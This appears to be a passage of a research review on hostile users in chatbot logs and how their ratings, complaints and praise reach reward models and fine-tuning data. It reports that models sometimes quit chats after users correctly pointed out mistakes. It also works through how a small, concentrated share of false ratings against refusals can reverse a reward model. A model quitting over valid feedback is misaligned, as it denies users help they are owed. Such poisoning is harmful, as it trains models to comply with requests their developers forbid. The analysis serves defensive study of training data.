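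Hostility rates differed far more between models for first messages than for messages sent after a reply. They ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% for first messages and from 0.34% to 2.26% for later ones. The lowest first-message rate rests on only six flagged messages, so the coefficient of variation across all 24 models is a more reliable comparison. This measure, the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 1.14 for first messages and 0.44 for later ones. Removing duplicated openings lowered the first figure to 0.88, still twice the second. Most of the variation between models therefore reflects who uses them and what those people want.

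But Zeng and colleagues' checks of their harassment and hate flags imply that only about 13% marked content aimed at the assistant, and most of the rest marked requests for toxic text. Someone who wants a racist joke has a good reason to pick a model that won't refuse, so the thirteenfold range may reflect where people go for such material more than where they abuse the chatbot.

Selection can occur because different people choose different models or because the same people save certain prompts for models they expect to comply. The site's battle mode prevented both by assigning two anonymous models at random, while the other modes let visitors choose. The released data do not show which mode each conversation used. Including battles makes the models' audiences look more alike than they were when people could choose, so Zeng and colleagues treat first-message hostility as a lower bound on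 selection.

The share of conversations with flagged messages can differ widely even between models from one family. By Zheng and colleagues' counts, 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B contained a flagged user message of any kind, compared with 22.8% for the larger Vicuna-33B, where most of the flagged material was sexual. The larger model is unlikely to have provoked seven times as many explicit requests. A particular group probably sought it out, or a few people sent it the same prompts repeatedly, since the counts include duplicates.

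Provocation may still explain part of the sevenfold range in later messages, but selection affects those messages too, because people who have been hostile once tend to continue. When Zeng and colleagues flagged messages by word pattern, the odds of a flagged message were about 27 times as high if the user's previous message had also been flagged. When they used harassment labels instead, the odds were about 45 times as high.

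### Jailbreaks come first, insults later

Coercion is most common in the first message of a conversation, while abuse becomes more common as the conversation goes on. Zeng and colleagues searched the first twelve user turns for word patterns associated with each. Coercive patterns, mainly jailbreaks and demands, matched 1.14% of first messages and 0.53% of second ones, then rose to only 0.74% by the twelfth. People who want to break a model's rules often start by pasting in a prepared text. Patterns for profanity, insults and threats rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% by the twelfth.

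Zeng and colleagues found that the hostility rate still rose, from 0.53% at the second turn to 1.25% at the twelfth, when they followed only conversations that lasted at least twelve turns. This check keeps the group the same at every turn. Without it, the rate could rise simply because angry people have longer conversations and so make up more of the later turns.

They attribute this to frustration building up over a session. That is plausible, but the flags are weak evidence for it, because most are for profanity, and profanity flags were often false alarms. If long conversations contain more role-play, some of the rise may come from stories that grow cruder even though the user isn't frustrated. The evidence for the opening peak is stronger, because jailbreak flags were usually correct, although many of them are for the same few texts.

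Conversation length affects which kinds of hostility a log contains. Only about 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn, and 3.7% go beyond ten, so a corpus like this contains plenty of opening jailbreaks and few of the late turns where insults would build up. A product whose users talk for hours could have the reverse mix, even with the same people.

### Arenas, companion apps and ordinary assistants

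Commercial chatbots differ from these research sites in purpose, price and whether people must register. The closest thing to a common measure is OpenAI's moderation tool, which researchers have run on several kinds of chat log, though in different versions.

WildChat, which was free and anonymous, has the highest rate for user messages at 6.05%. Zeng and colleagues found 3.65% in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many visitors came to compare models. Yan and colleagues report rates from 1.3% to 4.0% for chats that people chose to share from five commercial services. Perplexity, which people use mainly for search, had the lowest rate. Each log's conversations were also selected differently, so we can't conclude from these rates that anonymity itself causes the difference.

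Perplexity also has the lowest rate of flagged conversations in *sharetrawl*, the newer collection of shared chats. The collection's AI judge flagged 2.28% of Perplexity conversations, compared with 3.49% for Gemini, 4.13% for ChatGPT, 7.31% for Claude and 10.37% for Grok. These labels mostly mark misinformation, so they don't show which services have the most hostile users. Perplexity is a search product, and its low rate fits the idea that people looking for facts ask for less objectionable text.

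Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, show far higher rates. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. In 26.78% of the conversations, at least one turn scored above 0.5 for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm. Chu and colleagues warn that people post the sensational moments, so these results do not describe typical use.

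They also conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges. Their counts clearly support this only for self-harm. In the opening turn, 827 users and 679 chatbots crossed the harassment threshold for the first time, but in each of the next three turns, more chatbots than users did. The counts for sexual content and violence follow the same pattern. A screenshot may also begin in the middle of a chat, so the harmful exchange may have started before the first turn shown. On these apps, a threat can be part of a story the user and chatbot are writing together, and a count of threatening lines can't distinguish this from abuse of the product.

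### Can public logs stand in for production traffic?

OpenAI has compared WildChat with its private ChatGPT traffic to test whether outsiders could use old public chats to predict how often a new model would misbehave. Its researchers took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, removed the last answer from each and had a current model write a new one. An AI grader then counted failures such as invented facts or harassing text, and the researchers compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT conversations.

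Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that failure rates predicted from WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average. For a failure that occurs 30 times in 100,000 answers, that would mean predicting about 10 or about 90. In 95% of cases the prediction was within a factor of 11. Errors were much larger for failures involving tools and multi-step tasks, which are rare in WildChat. A closely related analysis, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), found an average error factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

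That is a surprisingly good result for chats from 2023 and 2024, but it covers only the models' failures. The researchers never compared how users behaved. If a model answers insults politely, the grader records no failure, however many insults there are. The failure rates might therefore match even if ChatGPT's users swore at it much more or much less than WildChat's visitors did, so the factor of three can't be used as a margin of error for the hostility rates in public logs.

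Williams and colleagues also published failure rates from ChatGPT itself. Harassing text appeared in 32.0 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5, 70.4 from GPT-5.1, 56.0 from GPT-5.2 and 63.4 from GPT-5.4, or between 0.03% and 0.07% of answers. These rates can't be converted into a rate of abuse by users, because a polite request for a cruel message to an ex-partner could produce a harassing answer, while the model could reply courteously to a furious user.

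The sample behind these rates is still close to what a study of preference training would need. It includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. If OpenAI ran a detector for directed hostility on the user messages in these conversations, it could publish the missing rate without releasing any chats.

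Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). The bans cover more than hostility, including breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions. Anthropic does not break them down by reason, so the sixteenfold rise over the year does not show how much the number of hostile users grew. The reports also omit the total number of accounts, so the percentage banned cannot be calculated from them. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and 42,000 succeeded.

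### How bans and ended chats change the log

Banning an account stops it from adding new conversations to the log, but the old ones remain unless the company removes them separately. If the banned person returns under a new account, one very hostile user appears in the log as two moderately hostile ones. This can make hostility look less concentrated than it is.

Some chatbots can also end a conversation themselves. Ensign and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Bing chatbot stopped responding when a conversation became confrontational, and users complained that this happened too often. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending a chat. The model is meant to use it only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect the user, and never when someone may be at risk of suicide or violence.

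Closing a chat cuts off the later turns, where insults tend to build up, so the share of hostile turns may fall even though the same people are just as angry. If they open a new chat and carry on, one long hostile conversation becomes several short ones, and the share of hostile conversations goes up. Zo's designers tried a milder measure, a timeout during which the chatbot would not reply. Brinkman and Grudin found that the angriest users usually got angrier and kept cursing at it, so a timeout could add hostile messages to the log.

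How much a log would change depends on how readily a model quits conversations. Ensign and colleagues gave three open models the option to quit while continuing real conversations from WildChat and from a site for sharing ChatGPT chats. The models quit between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and on how the option was presented. Models quit more often when another model had written the earlier answers, and one method also produced false alarms. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimated a realistic range of 0.06% to 7%.

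Models left conversations because of abuse, but also because of sexual or disgusting content, and sometimes after a user had correctly pointed out a mistake. In those last cases, leaving early would cut short a conversation with a user whose feedback was right.

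## How hostile conversations enter feedback and fine-tuning data

A hostile conversation in a company's log affects a model only if the company uses part of it for training, such as a rating, a complaint, a prompt or an answer for the model to imitate. The table lists the main ways this happens.

| Route | What the company keeps | Who supplies the label | Where bad faith can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
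| Thumbs ratings | The rated answer, often with the whole conversation | The user | In the rating |
| Arena votes | A prompt, two answers and a vote | The user | In the vote |
| The next message | An answer and the user's reaction to it | A model that interprets the reaction | In a reaction that the model takes at face value |
| Prompts for annotators or AI raters | The conversation up to the answer in question | A paid annotator or an AI model | In the choice of prompts and the conversation so far |
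| Answers reused for fine-tuning | A conversation and an answer to imitate | The person or model that selects the answer | In the conversation so far, and in answers the user provoked |

Users choose the label themselves only when they give a thumbs up or down or cast a vote. On the other routes, they influence training through what they wrote. One conversation can also take several routes, for instance if a company trains a reward model on the thumbs ratings and sends the prompt to annotators.

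### What companies' terms allow

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, as Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the products that collect chats to improve their answers. Claude's terms changed in autumn 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, while Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes it as using chats "if you choose to allow us to".

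Ratings often fall under looser rules than chats. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT users can opt out of training for new conversations, but if they then press thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, if someone turns off the equivalent setting, Keep Activity, and still sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats along with it. Anthropic does not train on business customers' chats by default, but may do so when someone rates a response thumbs up or thumbs down.

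Someone who argues with a chatbot for an hour and then presses thumbs down submits the argument along with the rating. Ratings can also come from people whose other chats the company may not use, so the mix of users in its feedback data can differ from the mix in its chat data.

Privacy rules also limit what a company can find out about a rater. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the conversation behind a thumbs rating for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Removing these links protects users, but it makes it harder to notice when one person leaves many false ratings, unless the company checks first.

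Abusive chats can also help train a model other than the one the user was talking to. Anthropic may use consumer conversations flagged for safety review to train the models its safeguards team uses, even if the user has not allowed general training. A threat in one of these conversations could help train a detector to recognise threats without affecting how Claude answers.

The terms say what companies may do with these data. They don't say how many ratings a company uses or how it checks them.

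### Thumbs ratings in BlenderBot 3's public data

BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022, produced an unusually complete record of real users' ratings. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the chatbot's first three and a half months, all with adults in the United States who had agreed to share them. Users could press thumbs up or thumbs down on any reply, and after a thumbs down they could choose a reason. About 31% of users rated at least one reply.

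Xu and colleagues sorted the conversations using flags from the live site's existing safety classifier. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. They describe this split as fairly arbitrary. A single flag makes any conversation of fewer than 20 messages adversarial. A 1% threshold would have raised the adversarial share of conversations from 26% to 47%.

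The rule separates rude conversations from polite ones, but imperfectly. Paid reviewers judged 23.0% of users' messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in standard ones. Because there were many more standard conversations, these rates imply that about a third of inappropriate user messages were in conversations labelled standard.

BlenderBot's audience was also unusual. Adversarial conversations were much less common in a small trial before the launch, for which Meta recruited users through advertisements. After news stories and social media posts about the launch, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive. The 26% figure is therefore a poor guide to other chatbots. The dataset is more useful for comparing how the two groups rated the replies.

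Xu and colleagues report likes and dislikes as percentages of the bot's replies, so the counts in the last two rows below are calculated from those percentages. For instance, users liked 1.476% of the 799,604 replies in adversarial conversations, or about 11,800.

| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 | 26.4% |
| Bot replies | 1,962,639 | 799,604 | 28.9% |
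| Likes | about 50,600 | about 11,800 | 18.9% |
| Dislikes | about 47,600 | about 13,000 | 21.4% |

The totals are uncertain because Xu and colleagues count 51,338 liked replies elsewhere in the paper, but their percentages imply about 62,400. The shares still hold if the discrepancy affects both groups equally.

Adversarial conversations contained about 29% of the bot's replies but only about 19% of the likes and 21% of the dislikes. Users rated 3.1% of replies in these conversations, compared with 5.0% in standard ones, and even dislikes were less frequent per reply. Counting hostile messages would therefore have overstated how much these conversations contributed to the ratings.

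To check the ratings, Xu and colleagues had three paid reviewers judge each reply in a sample and took the majority view. The table shows how often the reviewers judged a reply good, depending on what the user had done.

| The user's rating | Standard: judged good | Adversarial: judged good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
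| Disliked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked for another reason | 71.1% | 65.9% |

Reviewers judged 80.9% of liked replies good in adversarial conversations, compared with 91.7% in standard ones. Part of this gap exists because the bot's replies were worse overall in adversarial conversations, so it is fairer to compare liked replies with unrated replies from the same type of conversation. By that comparison, likes in adversarial conversations were still informative, but much less so than likes in standard ones. In standard conversations, liked replies had about twice the odds of being judged good as unrated replies (11 to 1 versus 5.6 to 1). In adversarial conversations, their odds were only about 30% higher (4.2 to 1 versus 3.3 to 1).

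Dislikes were much less reliable than likes in both groups. Across all conversations, reviewers judged that 45.8% of the replies flagged as inappropriate were good. Some of these flags may have been malicious or careless, but people also differ in what offends them. Xu and colleagues think the high disagreement on dislikes shows how hard it is to judge a conversational reply.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many ratings the reviewers contradicted, either by judging a liked reply bad or a disliked reply good. When each kind of rating is weighted by how often users gave it, the contradicted share is about 28% for standard conversations and 33% for adversarial ones. Standard conversations supplied so many more ratings that they account for more than three quarters of the contradicted ones, so removing every adversarial conversation would have left most of the contradicted ratings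 in the data.

A user's rating can be correct even when reviewers disagree with it, since a reply that seems fine to a stranger may have missed what the user wanted. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine, so hostile language is a weak sign of an unreliable rating, at least for BlenderBot.

### Arena votes

An arena vote is easier to use than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating because it already compares two answers. The prompt, the two answers and the vote make up one training example for a Bradley-Terry reward model.

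If a visitor asks for help getting into someone else's email, and one model refuses while the other gives instructions, the visitor will probably vote for the instructions. That vote is a false rating if the developer wants a refusal. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names, which makes it harder to favour a particular company but doesn't prevent such votes, because the visitor can still see which answer complied.

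### Judgments inferred from the next message

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, such as pressing a button, and notes that those who give it often have extreme opinions. Far more users write another message, which researchers can use as implicit feedback.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat and marked every user message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of complaint, or no feedback. The complaints were rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying so with a correction, and asking for missing information. Two of the researchers labelled about half of the conversations independently. Their kappa for separating praise, complaints and no feedback was 0.74, which is substantial agreement.

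Complaints were common, especially later in conversations, and praise was rare. Liu and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, label the same messages. When it had to judge every message in a conversation, it found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained any. On an easier test, where every message contained feedback, it found 69.2%. A company that tested its detector only on clear-cut examples would overestimate how well it works on real conversations.

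With this imperfect detector, Liu and colleagues compared the toxicity of prompts whose answers drew praise, prompts whose answers drew complaints, and random prompts, taking 1,000 of each from both corpora. In both, the prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones. The researchers read some of these conversations and found users praising the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the prompts that led to praise were jailbreak attempts, and users encouraged the model to get it to go further.

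These users push the model by thanking it, so a company that treats their praise as approval trains the model to repeat answers that the company's rules forbid. The difference in toxicity was small, though, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much of the praise was used this way.

They also checked whether complaints were mostly about refusals. They grouped similar answers and found that refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1% in WildChat. The rate did not differ meaningfully between answers that drew praise, complaints or neither, so a refusal was about as likely to draw a complaint as any other answer. This is mildly reassuring for a developer who worries that users' complaints will train a model out of refusing. But 2.5% of 1,000 answers is only 25 refusals, too few to reveal a moderate difference, and the detector missed most complaints.

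Liu and colleagues used KTO to train models on the praise and complaints, with mixed results. After training on feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the small model Vicuna-7B still scored 6.09 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, but fell from 26.0 to 21.33 on WildBench, a harder set based on real requests. Another small model, Mistral-7B, improved on both after training on WildChat feedback. The experiment did not separate hostile users' feedback from everyone else's, so the poor results could come from detection errors or ordinary differences in taste rather than hostility.

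A lack of feedback is also hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes, for example, that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoy it. If a company treats every uncopied answer as bad, it penalises good conversation. If it ignores answers that got no reaction, it learns only from people who react, and those who react most may include the ones trying to manipulate the model.

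One partial remedy is to limit which reactions count. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of small models that learn from their users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and giving no label when the reaction is unclear. By this rule, a programmer's report that the code crashed counts for more than a user's insistence that the chatbot has the wrong date for a treaty, although the programmer could still be lying.

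### How a complaint becomes a training pair

DPO needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, but a complaint identifies only the worse one, so Wang and colleagues have the model write the better one.

WildFeedback is a dataset based on WildChat in which GPT-4 labelled users' messages as satisfied, dissatisfied or neither. GPT-4 first derived its criteria from conversations that people had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, so a false rating could in principle affect the criteria and therefore the labels on conversations that nobody rated. Of the 88,920 conversations, about 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% contained satisfaction.

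DRIFT then works as follows:

1. Take an answer that drew a complaint and mark it as rejected.
2. Show the current model the whole conversation, including the complaint, with an instruction to improve.
3. Mark the model's new answer as chosen.
4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, then repeat with the updated model.

Suppose a user asks how to read his ex-wife's messages, the model refuses, and he calls it useless. The refusal becomes the rejected answer and the model's new answer becomes the preferred one, though no person checks whether the complaint was fair and no reward model checks whether the new answer is better. The pair does little harm if the new answer also refuses, perhaps more tactfully, but if the complaint gets the model to comply, the pair teaches it to prefer complying. The outcome depends on how well the model resists pressure before this training.

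On average, the complaints were useful training data. Wang and colleagues first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 491 conversations in which a revised answer turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one, which raised its WildBench score from 48.66 to 49.11. Two rounds of DRIFT training on about 11,000 complaints then raised the score to 51.69. WildBench covers creative writing, reasoning, mathematics, information seeking and coding, so a higher score doesn't show whether the model became more willing to give in to angry users.

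Wang and colleagues also tested SPIN, which treats the answer that satisfied the user as the chosen one and a new answer from the model as the rejected one. If someone praised a jailbroken answer, SPIN would train the model to prefer it, whereas DRIFT would never use it. SPIN did much worse, and its WildBench score fell to 37.86 after two rounds. Wang and colleagues think this probably happened because the fixed set of satisfying answers became outdated as the model changed. They do not attribute it to bad-faith praise.

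Some methods also use what the complaint says. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini use users' complaints to rewrite the answers that drew them, then trained smaller models on the results. This helped on MT-Bench, but on WildBench the smaller models did better when GPT-4o-mini had answered the original request without seeing the complaint. Using the content of complaints gives bad-faith users another way to corrupt the training data. If a user insists that a treaty was signed a year later than it was, and the rewriting model includes the wrong date in its answer, the next model is trained on that error.

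### Meta's pipeline for its social chatbots

Companies can reduce users' influence by taking only the prompts from them and getting the labels elsewhere. Google, for example, pays reviewers to read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. It uses their work to improve its models.

Nie and colleagues report that the characters produce millions of logged conversations, far too many to train on, so the team selects a small part in three steps. The first step filters for safety and privacy. The live product already rejects unsafe prompts and replies automatically, and safety classifiers check conversations again when the team samples them. These checks should remove much of the open abuse and explicit material, but a calm user who makes false claims may well pass both, since the checks look for unsafe content.

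The second step removes near-duplicates. A model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system removes some of the prompts whose lists are similar. This should catch copies of a jailbreak text in which users have changed a few words, which a search for exact duplicates would miss. It would not stop someone who finds a new wording each time.

In the third step, the team adjusts the sample's mix. At least 10% of the sample must be first turns of conversations, and no character may supply more than 3%. The team also balances language, region, conversation length and purpose. Because jailbreaks are most common in opening messages and insults build up later, the balance between short and long conversations affects which kind of hostility remains. Nie and colleagues list no per-user limit among the main constraints, so a very active person who talks to many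 characters could still contribute a lot of the data.

Annotators then see the character's description, the conversation so far and one or more replies. They answer questions about the replies, rank them by how engaging they are, or rewrite poor ones. The original user's opinion plays no part in these labels, so a user who curses a character for a good reply doesn't affect how that reply is labeled.

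Annotators' labels are noisy too. In one experiment, three annotators judged the same pairs of replies from user conversations. Nie and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on all the pairs, using one annotator's label picked at random for each. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, the two models were 70.9% and 71.0% accurate, up from 66.8% before this training. Honest disagreement among annotators did little harm here. The result does not extend to labels that are all wrong in the same direction, as a group of bad-faith raters might produce.

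Meta also turns user conversations into fine-tuning data through rejection sampling. For each prompt from recent conversations, one of Meta's models writes several new replies, and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring reply goes into the training set if it scores above a fixed threshold. The team rebuilds this dataset for every new version of the chatbot and mixes it with safety examples and general training data.

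Fine-tuning a chatbot to imitate logged replies risks teaching it inappropriate ones. In BlenderBot's data, reviewers judged 2.4% of the bot's replies inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in standard ones. Given the number of replies in each group, adversarial conversations contained about 62% of the inappropriate replies. A company that fine-tuned on logged replies without checking them would therefore get most of its inappropriate examples from conversations where someone may have been provoking the bot. Users' own messages are even worse examples for a chatbot to imitate, and adding them to BlenderBot's training data reduced the quality of its replies.

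Xu and colleagues point out that a chatbot should also behave well with adversarial users, and it can hardly learn to do so if developers discard every hostile prompt. A furious message followed by a good reply is useful training data, as long as someone other than the furious user labels it.

Choosing prompts for training can accidentally favour certain conversations. For reinforcement learning, Meta wanted prompts that were difficult for its chatbot, and a common approach is to pick those whose replies get low reward scores. Nie and colleagues found that long conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty, so this rule selected four times too many role-play and romantic chats. They switched to prompts where the scores of different replies varied most. The new rule could favour jailbreak attempts if the chatbot sometimes refuses them and sometimes complies, but Nie and colleagues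 do not report whether it did.

The earlier part of a conversation can also influence the model, even when the label is sound. Chatbots tend to continue in the style of the messages before them. Nie and colleagues tested this by removing all emojis from the text the reward model saw, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The team concluded that the chatbot had learned to use emojis from the conversations in its prompts, and began cleaning the prompts before training.

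Insults or crude language might spread in the same way when a user has spent twenty messages provoking a character into trading them. Nie and colleagues did not test this, and their safety filters would probably remove the worst cases. But rating only the last reply would not prevent it, because the chatbot also trains on the earlier messages.

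## When a small share of false ratings changes a reward model

All of these routes let some false ratings into the training data. The harm depends on how many there are and which answers they concern. A reward model can still learn to rank answers correctly when almost a third of the ratings are wrong, provided the errors are random. But if the false ratings all concern one kind of answer, they can reverse the ranking for that kind even when they make up a fraction of one percent of all ratings.

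### Errors scattered at random

Suppose that a share p of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that a share e of all ratings, picked at random, come out reversed. A vote for A can then come from someone who prefers A and whose rating survived, or from someone who prefers B and whose rating came out reversed:

observed share for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting one half from both sides gives a more telling form:

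observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Random reversals pull every result towards a tie by the same factor, and they change the winner only when e exceeds one half. The table shows the results for p = 0.8. The last column is the reward gap that a Bradley-Terry model would learn, which is the logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B.

| Share reversed (e) | Observed share for A | Learned gap |
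|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.794 | 1.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | −0.24 |

With 1% of ratings reversed, the gap shrinks by less than 3%. With 30% reversed, about a third of the gap remains, so A still scores higher.

An error in the sign of the gap is worse than an error in its size, because a small gap in the right direction is still useful. If the penalty strength β is 0.1, reinforcement learning ideally multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving A rather than B by about 130 for a gap of 0.49, and divides them by about 11 for a gap of −0.24. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this stage can turn a minor error in the rewards into a large change in behaviour.

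Random errors also make learning slower. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) shows that when good and bad answers are hard to tell apart, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the share of reversed ratings. By that rule, 1% of reversed ratings requires 4% more data, 30% requires about six times as much, and 45% requires a hundred times as much. Im and Li tested DPO and two related methods on statements a model might make about itself. Accuracy fell sooner for statements about wanting to remove safety precautions than for a second topic, where the model's internal representations of the two sides were more than three times as far apart.

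In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar test on reward models by randomly swapping up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. Swapping 10% lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two models by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped, and it fell to chance only at 50%. The average gap in reward shrank much sooner, halving at 16% for the smaller model and at 33% for the larger one. For p = 0.8, the formula above gives a halfway point of 22%.

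Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the undamaged model. The model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking at random. But the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

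Experiments on false ratings usually reverse a share of the labels deliberately. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reverses 20% or 40% of them, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reverses up to 40%, with some examples more likely to be reversed than others. Both do this to test training methods that tolerate errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that when half of the training labels were random, average accuracy on a standard test of reward models fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Accuracy on the safety questions started at 89.7% and stayed above 74% at every noise level except completely random labels.

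Ordinary preference data already contains many errors. Im and Li cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. Another 1% of false labels, scattered at random, would hardly matter.

### Errors that fall on one kind of answer

Suppose a service collects 100,000 ratings, of which 1,000 (1%) are false. Of the false ratings, 800 are complaints about justified refusals, which received only 400 ratings from honest users. False ratings then make up 67% of the 1,200 ratings of justified refusals, but only 0.2% of the rest of the data.

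If we treat each rating as a vote between refusing and complying, the formula applies to the refusals separately. Suppose 80% of honest raters favour refusing. If e is 67%, the observed share favouring refusal falls to 40%, and the reward model learns to score complying higher.

Even this understates the problem, because the formula assumes that errors go both ways. A random reversal sometimes helps the refusal, by turning an honest vote against it into a vote for it. A user who always votes against refusals never helps it. If such users cast a share e of the votes, support for refusing is (1 − e)p, and the majority changes when

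e > 1 − 1/(2p)

When 80% of honest raters favor refusing (p = 0.8), one-sided votes against refusing reverse the majority once they exceed 37.5% of the votes on these comparisons, compared with 50% if honest raters all agreed. In the hypothetical service, which has 400 honest raters on these comparisons, just over 240 such votes would be enough, and 240 is 0.24% of all ratings. With all 800 one-sided votes, observed support for refusing falls to 27%.

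The limit is even lower for borderline requests, where careful raters disagree. If only 55% of them favour refusing, one-sided votes can flip the majority once they make up just over 9% of the total. Wu found something similar by swapping 30% of the labels and varying which pairs were affected. Swapping labels on the pairs with the clearest winners changed the smaller model's ranking on 23% of test pairs, close to the 20% for random swaps. Swapping them on the closest calls changed it on 40% and nearly destroyed the signal.

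An overall accuracy check could easily miss a reversal on refusals. Refusals make up 1.2% of the ratings in the invented service, so a reward model that got every one of them wrong would lose at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on a test set with the same mix.

### How the errors spread to other prompts

The share of false ratings within one kind of answer depends on which answers the reward model treats as the same kind, because ratings on one prompt also affect scores on other prompts that share its features.

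Correct ratings from paid annotators can reduce the damage. Suppose the company adds 2,000 comparisons in which annotators correctly judged refusals of dangerous requests. If the reward model picks up the same features in both sets, the 800 false ratings fall from 67% of the relevant data to 25%.

False ratings on one kind of request can also change how a reward model scores responses to others. Users might complain only about refusals to help with hacking, but most refusals open with an apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. If the reward model learns to score this wording low, it will also mark down refusals to explain how to make a bomb, even if nobody complained about those.

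In an extreme case, a reward model can reverse a preference that every rater shares. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for simple reward models that add up weighted features of an answer. Suppose that all raters are honest and the model's only feature is whether the answer refuses. All 500 people who rate answers to a bomb request prefer the refusal. Another 5,000 people rate answers to harmless requests, and 90% of them prefer a real answer. Refusals have then won 1,000 votes and lost 4,500, so the model gives refusing a negative weight and scores the refusal of the bomb request lower than the answer that complies.

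A reward model can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, but it learns from the ratings how much that difference should affect its scores. If few ratings concern dangerous requests, a few hundred false ones can change how the model scores responses to them.

### Raters who want different things

The calculations so far assume that each pair of answers has a right order and that some ratings reverse it. In practice, raters may follow different standards, and the reward model is trained only on their votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such a mixture.

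The reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if it has unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs and can give every answer its own score. An answer's Borda count, which comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule, is the chance that a random rater prefers it to another answer picked at random. Halpern and colleagues prove the result by showing that the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so answers with higher Borda counts get higher scores.

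Under this rule, a minority can decide the order even when the majority wins every direct vote. Suppose someone asks for help getting into an ex-partner's email, and raters compare a refusal, clear instructions and muddled instructions. Sixty percent of the raters rank the refusal first, the clear instructions second and the muddled ones last. The other 40% want the instructions, so they rank the clear ones first, the muddled ones second and the refusal last.

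- The refusal beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, so its Borda count is 0.60.
- The clear instructions get 40% against the refusal and 100% against the muddled ones, so their Borda count is 0.70.

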